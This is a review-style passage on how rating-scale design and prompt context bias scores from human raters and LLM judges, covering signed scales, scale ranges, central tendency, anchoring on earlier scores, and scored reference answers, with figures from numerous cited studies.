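Their explanation is that "not at all successful" is ambiguous, and people use the numerals to decide what it means. Next to a 0 it seems to mean a lack of success, but next to a −5 it seems to mean failure, and few people regard their lives as a failure.

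People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number in front of an interviewer. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by having 101 students fill in a questionnaire anonymously. Half rated themselves and half rated their parents. The signed scale raised both sets of ratings by amounts that did not differ reliably, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the main cause.

In a third experiment, 22 students drew conclusions from another person's answers. One man had rated his satisfaction with his health one step above the bottom of the scale. Students who saw this answer as a −4 guessed that he had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, and those who saw it as a 1 guessed 1.0. The numerals therefore affect both people who give ratings and people who read them.

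Later results are mostly similar. In 31 experiments across eight surveys, people were generally less likely to choose zero or a negative number than the equivalent number on a 0-to-10 scale. The effect can be weak, though. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes a 1993 test that varied both the numerals and the words at the bottom of the scale. The words changed how many people chose the midpoint and the lowest point, but the distributions were otherwise nearly identical.

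Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, found the opposite shift. They asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the first question, 82% of people using the signed scale chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 71% using the 0-to-10 scale. Average answers were lower on the signed scale for all five questions, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used negative numbers to show how serious they think climate change is.

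One possible explanation for both results is that the zero on a signed scale clearly separates good from bad, so people move to the side they believe in. Most people think their lives have gone fairly well and that climate change is harmful, so their ratings move up in the German survey and down in the later one. If this is right, a signed scale would raise the ratings of decent AI outputs and lower those of poor ones, but none of these surveys asked about AI outputs.

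Renumbering a scale can shift answers even when neither version has negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua mention that when the Pew Research Center renumbered a political ideology question from 0–6 to 1–7, fewer people chose the midpoint and more chose the lower end.

### Scales for synthetic speech and text

Tests of synthetic speech use both all-positive scales and scales that run from negative to positive. In *TTSDS2* (2025), a text-to-speech benchmark paper, listeners rated single samples from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent") and compared pairs of samples on a scale from −3 (A is much worse) to 3 (A is much better). Negative numbers suit the comparison because 0 naturally means that the two samples are equally good.

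Researchers disagree more about the labels. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019) lists its five as "poor", "bad", "fair", "good" and "excellent", while *BnTTS* (2025), which also covers speech, puts "Bad" below "Poor". A rating of 2 therefore means "bad" on the first scale and "poor" on the second.

Both studies also let listeners use half points. The 2019 study reports slightly finer resolution at the top of the scale. Suppose all listeners think one voice deserves 4.0 and another 4.4. With whole numbers they give both a 4, but with half points they give the better voice a 4.5. The gain is smaller if listeners disagree, because some will give the better voice a 5 even with whole numbers, which raises its average.

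Researchers also collect ratings with sliders. In *Location, Location* (2021), listeners used a slider to rate naturalness on a five-point scale, but the study was about marking errors in intonation and did not test the slider.

Schwarz and colleagues cite older survey research on rating scales. One review recommends about seven points, and a 1990 study found that scales with a word for every point were more reliable than scales with words only at the ends. It is hard to check whether this holds for speech, because Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, found that most speech papers from 2021 and 2022 do not report their labels, increments or instructions to listeners.

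### Five, ten or a hundred

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items were drawn equally from six collections covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, answers to open-ended questions, and news summaries. The students used the three scales about a week apart. All raters could give fractions, such as 3.7 out of 5 instead of 74 out of 100, so any difference between the scales comes from the size of the numbers, not the number of available steps.

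For each item, the researchers compared the students' and the models' average scores. The last column below is calculated from the fourth with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Scale | ICC, people with models | Average gap, as a share of the scale | ICC, average of 12 people | ICC, one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.65 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.57 |
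| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.63 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0-to-5 scale gives the best overall agreement between people and models. Its lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013, which is too small to mean much with 150 items. It also did best in only four of the six collections, with 0 to 100 ahead for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 ahead for open-ended questions.

The poor result for 0 to 10 is odd, because if longer scales were harmful, 0 to 100 should have done worst. Much of the dip comes from the six men. Their ICC with one another was 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.836 on 0 to 10 and 0.898 on 0 to 100, while the women's stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. Li and colleagues discuss this as a gender difference, but with six men and six women, one or two men who used the 0-to-10 scale unusually might explain it.

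On the open-ended questions, the ICC between people and models on the 0-to-5 scale was only 0.517, but their average gap was the smallest of any collection, at 0.085 of the scale, or less than half a point. The ICC is probably low because the answers were close in quality.

Li and colleagues also converted all scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how consistent each model's scores were across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.949 for toxic language but 0.740 for open-ended questions. The lowest was 0.433, for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales on the open-ended questions. Part of this disagreement is probably random, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. Without a second run on the same scale for comparison, it's unclear how much the scale contributed.

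### Shifting five points up or down

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models rate the coherence of news summaries on four five-point scales with different starting numbers: 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The summaries came from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 that people had already rated. The study used Spearman's correlation to measure agreement. It compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

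The table shows results for two judges, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. The "corrected" columns are explained below.

| Scale | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, corrected | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
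| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The Qwen model agreed much better with people on the usual 1-to-5 scale than on a 2-to-6 scale. But the Llama model did best on a 3-to-7 scale, so the usual scale is not always the best choice.

Models seem to be biased toward certain numbers. On the 2-to-6 scale, the Llama models mostly gave a 4, the midpoint, while Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model mostly gave a 2, the lowest score. The Qwen model also leaned toward 2 on the 0-to-4 scale, where 2 is the midpoint, so it may be biased toward the digit itself rather than a position on the scale. Fujinuma reports the same bias for Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model, but on the 2-to-6 scale this is mostly an artefact, because that model failed to produce a usable number about 98% of the time and the procedure recorded each failure as the lowest score.

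The correction, contrastive decoding, uses the fact that related models share such preferences. To produce a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including each digit. Fujinuma takes the main judge's probabilities and a smaller relative's probabilities and picks the digit with the highest value of

log p(main) − λ × log p(small)

where λ sets how strongly the small model counts. Suppose the main judge gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.50 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.40, and the small model gives them 0.60 and 0.05. Without the correction the judge answers 4. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the 4 gets −0.69 + 0.05 = −0.64 and the 5 gets −0.92 + 0.30 = −0.62, so the answer becomes 5. The small model's strong liking for 4 counts against it.

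This works because the small models have almost no ability to judge coherence. Their ratings mostly had close to zero correlation with people's, so their probabilities largely reflect a bias toward certain digits. When Fujinuma used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model for the subtraction instead, the 14-billion-parameter judge's correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell to 0.282, presumably because the subtraction also removed sound judgments.

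On average, the correction raised the Qwen judge's correlation by 11.7% in relative terms. It slightly hurt the Llama judge on two of the four scales, and considerable differences between scales remain. Fujinuma also chose λ and another setting separately for each scale using human scores for a tenth of the articles, which an evaluator without human scores couldn't do. No judge tested had more than 14 billion parameters, so much larger current models may behave differently.

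### Avoiding the ends

LLM judges may avoid the ends of a scale, as listeners in audio tests do. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency, which they call central-tendency bias, in ratings of the Clock Drawing Test. In this test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet a description of each score and 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

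GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, as close as the best image model the researchers had trained for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The other language models showed the same pattern, as did GPT-5 on 386 drawings from Thailand.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a rater who misjudges a 5 can only rate it too low. A fairer test is to compare GPT-5 with the trained image model. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, and the image model did so on 25.6%. The difference is statistically significant, but it is smaller than the raw counts at the ends suggest.

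Zhang and colleagues also note that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. They conclude that it can use the top score but underuses it. But a judge that only underused the top score would still give it more often to better drawings. The nearly equal counts suggest that GPT-5 doesn't detect what separates a 4 from a 5 for human scorers.

The effect of calibration examples fits that reading. When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, five for each score, GPT-5 scored 52% of the 5s correctly, up from 22%. Its accuracy on the 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tried removing the medical language, in case it made the model cautious about extreme scores, and GPT-5 then scored only 5% of the 5s correctly.

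Scores of 3 or less count as a sign of possible impairment. GPT-5 put 81% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5 above this threshold, GPT-5.4 put 45% there, and Gemini only 28%. A clinic that applied a threshold designed for human scores to Gemini's scores would flag nearly three quarters of the good drawings. Central tendency is also a problem in training, because a system whose best outputs get a 4 whether they deserve a 4 or a 5 gets little reward for improving.

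Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a judge's scores also depend on the order of the rubric's levels and on the symbols used to label them, such as letters or Roman numerals.

### Converting one scale to another

An evaluator who wants to compare scores from two scales usually matches the ends and converts everything between them along a straight line:

converted score = c + (x − a) × (d − c) / (b − a)

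Here x is a score on a scale from a to b, and the new scale runs from c to d. Converting a score from a −5 to 5 scale to a 0 to 10 scale gives x + 5.

The German survey can be used to check a conversion between the two ladders because it assigned them at random. Both groups should have been about equally successful in life, so with a correct conversion the same share of each group would pass any threshold. The table is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out the undecided.

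| Threshold, 0 to 10 | Share at or above it | Same threshold by the formula, −5 to 5 | Share at or above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 86% | 0 | 96% |
| 7 | 51% | 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 30% | 3 | 54% |
| 9 | 9% | 4 | 18% |
| 10 | 3% | 5 | 4% |

About half the people gave a 7 or higher on the unsigned scale, but more than three quarters gave a 2 or higher on the signed scale, which is supposedly the same threshold. The closest signed match for 7 is 3, which 54% of people reached. Likewise, 5 matches 1, which 87% reached, and 10 matches 5. After adding 5 to the signed scores, an unsigned 5 corresponds to a 6 and a 7 to an 8, but a 10 stays at 10. No straight line fits all three pairs, because a line through the lower two would turn the 10 into an 11.

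Matching scores by the share of people who reach them is a better method, and it can follow a curve. It requires both groups to rate the same items, or items of equal quality, and assumes that both scales put the items in the same order. Fujinuma's Qwen judge breaks that assumption. A conversion that keeps higher scores higher, such as adding 1 to every score, cannot change a rank correlation. The judge's correlation with people was 0.468 on the 1-to-5 scale and 0.313 on the 2-to-6 scale, so no such conversion can turn one set of scores into the other.

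Conversion also can't separate items that the rater scored the same. An evaluator could stretch GPT-5's clock scores so that a 1 becomes a 0 and a 4 becomes a 5. This would correct the scores of the 57 drawings at the bottom and the 60 at the top, but it would introduce errors for drawings that had correctly received a 1 or a 4. Someone would have to rate the drawings again to tell them apart.

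## An earlier score left in view

When someone rates an output a second time, the first score is often still visible. This happens routinely in automated pipelines. An LLM judge scores a draft, the pipeline sends back anything below the acceptance threshold for revision, and the judge scores the new version with a log of the previous attempts in its prompt. Unlike the score of the previous item or of a reference answer, this earlier score is supposed to be a verdict on the same piece of work.

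### Eight judges and a random earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether LLM judges can ignore such a score. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional answers, replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor, and then kept the texts fixed.

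Eight language models scored these answers from 0 to 5, with an acceptance threshold of 4. Across three conditions, the prompt contained no history, a note that the answer was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99 but presented it as a real evaluation. Each model scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

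The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the one with no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
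| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the effect was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not consistently less affected, since the middle-sized Llama was affected least. Claude's interval is wide because its scores fell much more for some texts than for others. The number of acceptance decisions that change also depends on how many scores are close to 4, so Gemma's small shift changed more decisions than DeepSeek-R1's larger one.

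Code review scores barely changed, falling by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.282 to 0.338 for the other kinds of task. Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could have exaggerated the effect. But scores also fell by 0.227 on average in the 60 combinations of judge and text where the score without history was between 3 and 4.5.

### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

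If the earlier score works as a numeric anchor, a 1.0 should lower a rating more than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and one creative-writing answer that had shown a strong effect. The answer averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the note about a revision and 4.36 with an earlier score.

Without history, GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 0.926 to 5 as the first digit of its score and 0.074 to 4. With an earlier score in the history, the probability of a 4 was almost 1, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers conclude that adding the history mattered much more than the number in it. GPT-4.1 may have treated the history as a sign that the text had already failed once, which would be a different effect from being pulled toward a number.

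However, GPT-4.1's average of 4.36 means that it also used decimals, so its scores could have varied between 4.0 and 4.9 without changing the first digit. Only the smallest of three Llama models showed a similar pattern, and only weakly.

A second experiment on GPT-4.1 had a different result. It used a single summary and mainly tested two remedies. One was to tell the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other was to warn it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported slopes and assume a straight-line relation between the earlier score and the new one.

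| Prompt | No history | With an earlier score | Change | After a 1.0 | After a 3.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

With the ordinary prompt, an earlier score of 3.9 hardly changed the new score, while a 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8. Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 follow the earlier score more closely. The warning removed the effect of the earlier score's size, but the judge still gave about half a point less whenever there was a history.

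The warning also raised the score when there was no history to disregard. This is why the summary passes the threshold of 4 on average with the warning and fails with the ordinary prompt, although the history lowered its score by about the same amount in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at scores given with a history would wrongly conclude that the warning had reduced the history's effect.

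These experiments don't establish why the earlier score had an effect. It may have acted as a numeric anchor or as a sign that the output had already failed. Every earlier score was below 4, because such a pipeline doesn't re-evaluate accepted outputs. Testing an earlier score of 4.9 would help to separate the explanations, since an anchor that high should raise the new score and wouldn't signal failure. The prompt with the earlier score also contained an attempt number, and no condition replaced the score with an irrelevant number in the same place. Each task had only one answer. Developers using newer judges would have to measure the effect again.

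### When moving toward an earlier score is reasonable

An earlier score normally carries information. Suppose a judge's own impression of an answer and an earlier judge's score are both unbiased but noisy measurements of the same quality. If their errors are independent, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − k) × own impression + k × earlier score

k = V(own) / (V(own) + V(earlier))

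V is the error variance of each measurement, and k is the weight on the earlier score. If the judge's impression is 4.3 with a variance of 0.2, and the earlier score is 2.5 with a variance of 0.8, then k is 0.2 and the estimate is 3.94. A careful judge would therefore move toward the earlier score, and the answer would fall below a threshold of 4. If the earlier score belongs to an older draft, it is less informative about the present one, so k should be smaller.

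GPT-4.1's scores for the summary fit this formula fairly well. With the ordinary prompt, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27 points, as if the judge had given the earlier score about a quarter of the weight. That weighting could be sensible if the earlier scores were real, but they were random, and the judge had no way to detect this.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes a similar argument about people. He discusses a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who told workers that an AI system predicted students' exam results with 85% accuracy and arranged the practice trials to match, though its accuracy in the main task was about 60%. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers when the prediction was wrong and better when it was right. Collins argues that following advice from a source described as reliable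 is not a bias, and that people often give good algorithms too little weight.

Leaving the earlier score in view makes the new rating less independent. In the example above, a pipeline that averages the two ratings should get (4.3 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.4. If the second judge has already moved to 3.94, the average is 3.22, because the earlier score counts once directly and again through its effect on the second rating. The two ratings also appear to agree more than they would have independently. Someone who asks for a second opinion usually wants the independent 4.3, even if 3.94 is the better single estimate.

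### Messages with a wrong label attached

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested real decisions. A Llama model in a messaging-compliance system had classified 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. People checked its labels, and 219 were right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then classified all the messages again, with and without a label from an earlier evaluation. That label was the Llama model's actual mistake for the 222 messages it got wrong, and a randomly chosen wrong label for the other 219.

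| Prompt | Classifier's errors corrected, without / with the label | Accuracy on the other messages, without / with a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 21.6% / 11.3% | 76.3% / 68.5% |
| Step by step | 36.9% / 22.5% | 68.0% / 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% / 22.5% | 74.4% / 74.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, showing the earlier label halved the number of corrections. In the second group, GPT-4.1 was right on 167 messages when it saw no label. When it was shown a wrong label for those messages, it switched to that label on 17 of them (10.2%). A note saying that the message had been evaluated before, without giving the label, did not reduce corrections.

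The warning worked better here than on the summary. Accuracy on the second group no longer fell, and only 7 of 163 correct answers changed to the wrong label, but corrections still dropped by about a quarter. Step-by-step analysis raised the number of corrections but lowered accuracy on the second group even without a label. Its effect on the label's influence was uncertain. A warning that fails for a numeric score can help with a category, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the format may not be the reason.

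Every label in this test was wrong, so the test measured the harm from following labels but not the benefit. Without labels, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 messages right, slightly fewer than the classifier it was checking, and it got 52 wrong that the classifier had got right. When it saw the classifier's wrong labels, it made 23 fewer corrections. If seeing the classifier's real, correct labels had led GPT-4.1 to fix more than 23 of those 52, leaving the labels in view would have improved overall accuracy. But GPT-4.1 would also have agreed with more of the classifier's mistakes, making it a poorer check.

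### Reviewers who revise their own scores

The clearest test of people revising their own scores comes from peer review of scientific papers, where reviewers may change their scores after reading an author's reply, but few do. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial to test whether reviewers anchor on their initial scores.

In one experiment, 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, reviewed a fake paper about a tool that detects untrustworthy products. Half saw the main result as an animated chart showing a clear improvement. The other half saw only the first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page to see the full chart, and let them revise. Because the fault had nothing to do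 with the research, reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for it. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the group that saw the full chart from the start.

| Score | Initial, frozen chart | Revised | Full chart from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the other group. For the evidence score, this is reasonably good evidence against strong anchoring, because the revised average slightly exceeded the target. The overall score does not support the same conclusion. Its remaining gap was 0.13, with a 95% interval of about −0.44 to 0.70 based on the published variances. The frozen chart had lowered the initial score by only 0.52, so the interval includes the gap that would have remained if reviewers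 had not revised their scores at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores varied more than they had planned for.

Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who could revise changed their overall score, but the group's average still moved three quarters of the way to the target. A small number of revised scores is therefore weak evidence of anchoring. Reviewers with low confidence stayed further below their counterparts (5.62 compared with 6.15), but each group had only 13 reviewers. The trial also left out social pressures, which may lead reviewers, even without anchoring, to defend a first score their colleagues can see.

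### Error marks from an AI system

In machine translation, the earlier judgment that human raters see is often a set of error marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark likely errors in English-to-German translations. Professional translators corrected the marks and then rated each translation from 0 to 100. The average rating was 81.8 when translators started without marks and 76.7 when they started with GPT-4's, and the number of marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63.

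The marks may have made translators too harsh, or translators without them may have missed real errors. With the marks, the Spearman correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, but both raters saw the same marks, so they could have agreed more under either explanation. The assisted scores also correlated more closely with a separate set of expert ratings, which is better evidence that translators without the marks had missed real errors.

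The researchers inserted obvious nonsense into some translations without marking it. Assisted translators marked it 71% of the time, and unassisted ones 56%. But unassisted translators more often scored the corrupted version below the original (86% against 76%). When GPT-4 had found no errors, translators added none in nearly nine cases out of ten. This could be because GPT-4 rarely misses errors or because translators trust it when it finds none.

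Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested trust more directly by planting false marks among real ones. They took passages in which three earlier raters had found no error and marked them as major errors. On average, professional translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Raters differed widely, with one English-to-German rater keeping 78.8% and the median rater 13.5%.

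Raters also edited earlier marks selectively, keeping 81% to 83% of their own, 62% to 67% of another person's and about 48% of an AI system's, although nobody told them whose marks they were seeing. To test whether this editing improved the ratings, Riley and colleagues compared groups with no rater in common, so that agreement could not come from a shared set of marks. For English to German, the share of translation pairs that two groups ranked the same way rose from 0.572 to 0.659 when both groups edited earlier human marks. Starting from an AI system's marks also brought raters closer to these edited human annotations in nearly every comparison. Most of the benefit came from errors that the first rater had missed.

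An earlier mark can improve a rating and still bias it toward the mark's source. Zouhar and colleagues found that a GPT-4 translation system ranked first both in the assisted ratings and in those of the GPT-4 tool that had supplied the marks. GPT-4 may simply have translated best, but they treat this as a weakness of the method and suggest taking the marks from two different models.

### Labels and values that people only have to confirm

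In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how large such a bias can be. They recruited 410 online annotators to label excerpts from community conversations, for example by the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or a Llama model. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

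Without suggestions, the annotators' majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the majority labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from annotators who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from those who had seen its suggestions.

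GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the rise of 0.32 came entirely from differences in the human labels. Some of it could be real improvement, because annotators working alone agreed only moderately and may have overlooked labels. But a developer who used the assisted labels as a benchmark would be grading GPT-4 partly against its own labels.

People also miss errors in tasks with a definite answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, some with deliberate errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of numbers that broke the rules for what to count.

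Having to enter the correct value made participants reject fewer suggestions, which suggests that effort is one cause of missed errors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three right ones had a clear effect. Among participants who had earlier answered a survey about AI, those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors.

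Everyone in this experiment worked with suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. The rules were hard, and people extracting the figures themselves might have made the same mistakes. The participants were also checking facts rather than rating quality, and quality ratings often have no definite answer to check against.

### Comparing people with LLM judges

GPT-4.1 switched to a wrong label on about 10% of the messages it would otherwise have got right, and professional translators kept 13% to 25% of planted false marks. These figures measure different things, because the first counts changed answers and the second counts marks the translators failed to remove, including any they might have agreed with anyway.

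The causes could also differ between people and LLM judges. Removing a mark takes a person some effort, as Beck and colleagues' result suggests, and a tired rater can save work by confirming the existing mark. An LLM judge produces a score of about the same length whether or not it agrees with the earlier one. Its behaviour may come from training on texts in which a second evaluation usually resembles the first, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this.

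The situations also differ. Liu and colleagues' reviewers remembered forming their first scores and then saw new evidence that justified a change. The LLM judges saw a number of unknown origin, and the text had not changed. A fair comparison of people and models would require showing human raters the same 20 answers with the same random earlier scores, which none of these studies did.

### Taking the score away

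If an LLM judge's new rating should be independent, the simplest remedy is to leave the earlier score out of its prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow allows it. The pipeline can store the score elsewhere and compare the two ratings afterwards. A note that the text is a revision may also need to be removed, since that note alone slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score for the creative-writing answer.

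Designers can hide an earlier verdict from human raters and still show them the evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Participants relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its label, reasoning and confidence. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped them when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When people judged only the sentences on which the assistant was least confident, overall accuracy was 91.3% with the evidence and 89.3% without it, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

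Another option is to collect the human score before revealing the automatic one. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a test on 35 handwritten exams, the human grader scored every exam before looking at any AI score and kept the two sets of scores in separate files. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experienced graders similarly wrote their own rubrics and scores first. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.54 with the automatic ones. When they later reviewed the automatic scores, they rated 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable. These results don't contradict each other, since several scores may be defensible for the same answer, but the review alone would not have shown how closely the automatic scores match the ones people give on their own.

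## Scored reference answers in the instructions of an LLM judge

Engineers often include a sample answer with its score in an LLM judge's prompt to show what the number means. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe doing this with a judge for a financial-advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted. They give no figures for that incident, but it led them to test the parts of a judging prompt one at a time.

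### One prompt with movable parts

The prompt has four parts. The first is a task description, which requires the judge to write feedback and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The second is a reference answer with its score in the heading, and the third is a rubric that describes what earns each score. The fourth, which the researchers never changed, contains the instruction and the response to judge.

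The baseline prompt lists the rubric from 1 to 5, uses ordinary digits and has no reference answer. The variants list the rubric from 5 to 1 or in random order, replace the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or add a reference answer scored 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Five models acted as judges, mainly on two sets of responses that people had already scored, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001).

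Li and colleagues compare each variant with the baseline using the flip rate, which is the share of responses whose score changes, and the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as zero. They also measure how well each prompt's scores correlate with human scores. The following invented scores for five answers show why the correlation is necessary.

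| | A | B | C | D | E | Flip rate | Mean absolute change | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Baseline prompt | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 0.67 |
| First variant | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| Second variant | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 0.6 | −0.18 |

The first variant changes A by two points and B by one, so the flip rate is 2/5 and the mean absolute change is 3/5. The second variant has the same figures, but it moves the judge away from people's opinions, while the first moves it toward them. The figures don't show this difference because they measure change from the baseline, which can be wrong.

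### How many scores changed

The table shows flip rates in percent, first for BiGGen Bench and then for FLASK.

| Judge | Reference marked 5 | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Rubric in random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 46 / 46 | 24 / 23 | 23 / 25 | 18 / 18 | 17 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 / 45 | 24 / 22 | 31 / 33 | 20 / 18 | 20 / 18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38 / 45 | 29 / 26 | 26 / 30 | 25 / 24 | 29 / 28 |
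| Qwen3 8B | 36 / 41 | 46 / 32 | 35 / 37 | 31 / 28 | 33 / 34 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35 / 49 | 31 / 27 | 28 / 33 | 25 / 26 | 22 / 23 |

Adding a reference answer marked 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores. In nine of the ten comparisons, it changed more scores than any rearrangement or relabeling of the rubric did. The exception was the smallest judge on BiGGen Bench, where reversing the rubric changed more. In most comparisons, the changed scores moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.6 points. The published figures for Qwen3 32B on BiGGen Bench imply an average of 2.0 points, which is so much higher that it may be a misprint.

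Li and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more stable. This holds for GPT-4o when the rubric changes, but on BiGGen Bench the reference answer changed more of GPT-4o's scores than it did for any other judge.

Some of these flips are probably noise. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the judges repeatable, but do not report running the baseline twice to check. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked GPT-5.4 at temperature 0 to find the best of four responses. It succeeded 72.5% of the time with one call per response and 77.1% when they averaged eight calls. Averaging identical calls would have made no difference, so the calls must have varied even at temperature 0.

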